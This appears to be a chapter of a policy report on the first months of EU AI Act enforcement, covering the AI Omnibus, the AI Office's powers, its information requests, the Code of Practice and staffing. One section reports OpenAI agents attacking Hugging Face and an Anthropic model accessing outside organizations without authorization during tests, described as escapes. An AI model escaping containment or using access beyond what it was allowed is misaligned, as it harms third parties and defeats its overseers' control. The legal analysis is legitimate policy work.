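Court papers give a rough idea of how many lawyers work on these cases. Two assistant attorneys general signed for Massachusetts in the Earnest case, and California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight staff lawyers. Others may have helped, so these are minimum figures. The FTC's whole privacy division had 44 people in August 2025.

Texas set up a team for privacy and technology cases in June 2024, three months before the Pieces settlement. *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (George and Newman, 2025) calls this a distinct change of priorities, though the state had already led joint cases over data breaches. The state hired private lawyers for the OpenAI suit, as it often does in large technology cases. Private lawyers make it possible for a small office to sue a company worth more than $1 trillion, but they take much of what they learn about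 AI with them when the case ends.

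## The first months of enforcement under the EU AI Act

The American states suing OpenAI rely mostly on consumer protection and nuisance laws that predate chatbots, while the EU passed a law for AI before it had a case. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed rules for others that it classes as high-risk, requires labels on chatbots and deepfakes, and puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models.

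Some of these duties are nearly as broad as Section 5. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks," such as large-scale cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model, but no article specifies how much mitigation is enough. The European Commission's AI Office has been responsible for working that out since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. By early December it had sent formal questions to dozens of companies, but it does not appear to have opened a formal proceeding against any of them or issued a decision.

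### Who enforces what

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models throughout the EU. National authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems, meaning the finished products people use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a role for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

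Lawmakers changed this division a week before enforcement began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act with effect from 27 July. It gives the AI Office sole charge of any AI system built on a model developed by the same company or corporate group, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

| What | Example | Enforcer |
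|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The model behind ChatGPT | AI Office |
| Systems built on the company's own model | ChatGPT itself | AI Office |
| AI in the largest platforms and search engines | A chatbot inside a social network | AI Office |
| Most other systems | A start-up's hiring tool that runs on another company's model | National authorities |
| Systems that EU institutions use | A translation tool for officials | European Data Protection Supervisor |

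National authorities remain responsible for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, regardless of who made the model.

Suppose a start-up in Lyon builds its hiring tool on an OpenAI model, and the tool rejects women more often than men. A French authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model, though the fault could lie in either. If OpenAI sold the same tool itself, the AI Office would handle the whole case.

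A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to investigate. The office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, explain why. Under the GDPR, the EDPB can order Ireland's data protection authority to investigate a company, as the General Court confirmed in 2025, but national authorities cannot order the AI Office to investigate.

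### What the Omnibus postponed

The strictest rules for AI systems cover high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards for companies were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A system on the market before its new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly.

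European authorities cannot bring a case like Massachusetts's against Earnest under the AI Act before December 2027, although the GDPR and discrimination law already apply to lenders. Until then, national authorities have little of the Act to interpret beyond the labeling rules and the bans.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. One is the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, which is what Clearview does. Data protection authorities had to interpret general rules on legitimate interests and biometric data to prohibit this, but the Act now bans it explicitly.

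The newest ban, added by the Omnibus, took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company violates the ban if it sells a system meant for that purpose, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This standard raises the same problem as the FTC's requirement of reasonable security, but lawmakers gave more guidance than the FTC gave retailers in 2005. The Omnibus preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. It considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. How unlikely is sufficient will have to be decided case by case.

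### The powers over models

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's increasingly intrusive powers. The Office can demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

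Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described the change on 2 August as the end of a grace period, because developers' duties had already applied for a year without penalties for violations.

A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding while declaring that it has no further grounds for action. This ends a case much as an FTC consent order does. Under the Omnibus, the office can do the same with AI systems. The commitments should be harder to undo than the FTC's order against Rytr, because the office can reopen such a case only if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. A new Commission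 could not reopen a case just because it interprets the law differently.

Under the procedure for AI systems, the office must also publish its decisions, with the company's name and the main content. This seems to include decisions to close a proceeding because it found no violation. A published decision that clears a debatable practice would help other companies more than another fine for a flagrant violation. The duty to publish is part of the rules for systems, but the Commission may well publish its decisions on models too.

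### Four months of questions

| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirmed requests to more than 30 companies |
| 11 September | A spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict or recall models |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control |
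| 14 October | The EU's technology chief discussed the requests in Dublin, and Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| By 24 November | The Commission asked both companies for more details |

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

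The word "simple" probably has a legal meaning. Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but faces a fine if it answers misleadingly, while it must answer a request made by formal decision. For models, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar escalation, but reports that companies must answer formal requests from the start. If a company ignores one, the Commission can send another, and the company can be fined if it ignores that one too.

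Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the questions on security had gone only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the office had already been talking closely with others. She wanted to know how these companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

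The larger group of letters was about copyright. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published little or nothing. Virkkunen said the office had written to those that had not published the summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Starting there is sensible because the office can check whether a summary exists without evaluating a model.

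Reports differ on what the number of recipients covers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reported that on 1 September the Commission confirmed more than 30 recipients on two tracks, safety and copyright. Euractiv had given the same figure for copyright alone. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the dozens of letters in its headline to the summer's security incidents, but most recipients were probably asked about their training data.

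*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. That overstated the case, since the office had so far sent letters and lawmakers had just postponed the high-risk rules. But Regnier was right that the powers exist, and the public mention of a recall may have encouraged companies to answer promptly.

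### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first report to identify the companies under scrutiny. The requests concerned an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations, both in the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Both incidents occurred during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

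Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to regard an agent's escape as putting it into service, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

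The comparison is more convincing than the legal argument. A company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of business, and nobody supplied the agents to Hugging Face. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions," but an escape does not meet the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk. It requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the law did not cover anything before release. OpenAI could reply that the duty begins at release and then also covers how the company built the model. On that reading, a company that never released an experimental model would owe nothing under the Act, however much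 damage the model did while escaping. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted this, but Scannell argues that they never envisaged the problem.

The Hugging Face attack took place in July, when the duties had applied for almost a year but the office could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. No court has considered whether the office can now impose fines for conduct from that period. Euractiv reported earlier in the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, so OpenAI either thought the Act might apply or preferred not to dispute the point.

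The Commission's later questions fit its theory. If the Act applies only when an escape affects the EU market, the office needs proof of that effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

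The companies may never force a ruling on this, because answering questions costs them less than a lawsuit. Their answers would not settle the scope of the exemption. A company that refused could ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision against it. The court would probably decide first whether the office had the power to ask, as the British courts have done with Clearview, and consider later whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

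### The Code of Practice as early doctrine

For now, model developers get most of their detailed guidance from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's AI business signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

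The Code makes the Act's general terms specific without waiting for a case. For example, the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay," and the Code gives its signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. An agency working case by case would have needed a late report, an investigation and a decision to set such a deadline, and companies could still have argued that it suited only the facts of that case.

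The Code has limited legal force. The Omnibus preamble confirms that it gives no presumption of conformity, which companies get by following an official EU technical standard. A signatory can cite the Code to show that it complies, but the AI Office can still find that it does not. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines do promise signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions.

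Developers that do not sign the Code must show that they comply in some other adequate way. Meta did not sign, but it cannot ignore the Code, because the AI Office would naturally judge an alternative by comparing it with what signatories do. Mätzler draws the same conclusion from the August letters, in which the office expected developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by other means. Not having signed would be a weak defence if the office asked Meta why its incident reports took ten days.

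The Code is clearer than the FTC's guidance about what is required, because its status is known and its text was public before anyone could be fined. Unlike most settlements, it is also general enough for any developer to use. Its weakness is that nobody has tested it against a company's actual conduct. Signatories write their own safety frameworks and have considerable discretion to decide which risks are acceptable. An agency or court will learn whether the Code gives them too much discretion only when a company misuses it.

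The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a related point in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify details such as how much computing power developers use and how their models scored in tests. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The case for verification seems strong, because a Code whose signatories assess their own compliance can produce paperwork without developing any legal doctrine.

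The Commission has used the same method for labels. By early August, more than 180 organizations had signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content. Under the Omnibus, signing this code also creates no presumption of compliance, but the Commission must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

### Staff in Brussels and in the capitals

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet, of the campaign group SaferAI, estimated that about 35 worked on enforcement. Agence Europe had reported similar figures about a month earlier, with 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety.

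Together the two teams are larger than the FTC's privacy division and much smaller than Ireland's DPC. The AI Office supervises fewer companies than either, but its work is more technical. The office can act on complaints about AI systems and has opened online tools for complaints and whistleblowers. It has more freedom than the DPC to choose its work because the Act, unlike the GDPR, does not require the regulator to see every complaint through to an outcome. Touzet wanted the office to use this freedom to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models.

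The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph, who thinks the office is significantly under-resourced, reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus has since added to the office's work by having it supervise AI systems as well as models. It also directs the Commission to provide adequate resources, without naming a figure, and lets the office recover its costs from companies whose systems break the rules. Sixty outside experts on the Scientific Panel can help with evaluations. The panel's special meeting on 9 October covered loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

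National authorities are further behind. The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name theirs, and almost a year later lawmakers cited delays in doing so as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, it reminded governments that effective enforcement depended on properly designated authorities with enough resources. It did not say how many countries had complied, and it does not appear to have published a current count. National representatives shared their experiences of banned practices and market surveillance at a meeting in Brussels on 18 November, so some countries are at work. In some member states, though, a company may still be unable to find out who will enforce the ban on intimate images.

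### One enforcer beside many

For models, the Act avoids much of what slowed the WhatsApp case, because the AI Office does not have to identify a lead authority, send a draft to other national regulators or wait for a board to settle disputes. Italy's Garante lost its case against OpenAI because the company had opened a subsidiary in Dublin, but such a move would not affect the AI Office's authority. A company can contest a fine directly in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Their ruling applies throughout the EU, unlike a national court's ruling on a GDPR fine.

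Nobody checks whether the AI Office is too lenient, whereas other data protection authorities reviewed the Irish regulator's draft decision on WhatsApp. If the AI Office accepts weak commitments from a developer, the developer will not appeal, and the national authorities have no vote. Campaign groups can complain in public, but they would struggle to challenge the decision in the EU courts, which generally hear challenges only from those a decision directly affects.

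Political pressure can also focus on a single enforcer. In July, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of a very big price, Soares reports. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, whereas the GDPR protects data protection authorities from their governments' instructions. No evidence has emerged that trade talks have influenced the AI Office, but most of the companies it will have to fine are American.

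For other AI systems, the Act still relies on many national authorities but changes how they settle disagreements. An authority that takes a system off its own market must notify the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months. This should be faster than the GDPR's procedure, because the first authority can act before any dispute is settled. But the Act's procedure helps only once a national authority has acted, and in the worst case a company could sell a hiring tool in countries that are not examining it.

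### The X case as a measure of speed

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is the best available guide to how quickly a central enforcer works. The law's main duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened a formal proceeding against X that December. It sent X preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, 24 months after opening the case. The national authorities took 33 to 44 months in the WhatsApp, Amazon and TikTok cases.

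Central enforcement was therefore quicker, though by less than the missing procedural steps might suggest. Christoph points out that the team behind the platform cases also had a larger staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law, which the office lacks. If the AI Office had kept to the same timetable, it would have opened its first formal proceeding in December 2026. At the pace of the X case, a proceeding opened in January 2027 would end in a decision in early 2029.

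The Commission also decided the easier questions first. In December 2025 it fined X over the design of its paid blue checkmark, its poor archive of advertisements, and its refusal to give researchers access to data. An official can check all three against the text of the law. The decision did not settle whether X had done enough about illegal content and disinformation, which is the question other platforms most need answered. The office faces a similar choice under the AI Act. A case over a missing summary of training data would be short and easy to win, but it would teach other developers little that they could not read in the Act. A case over whether a developer did enough to keep its models contained would take longer, and the office could lose it on the testing exemption alone.
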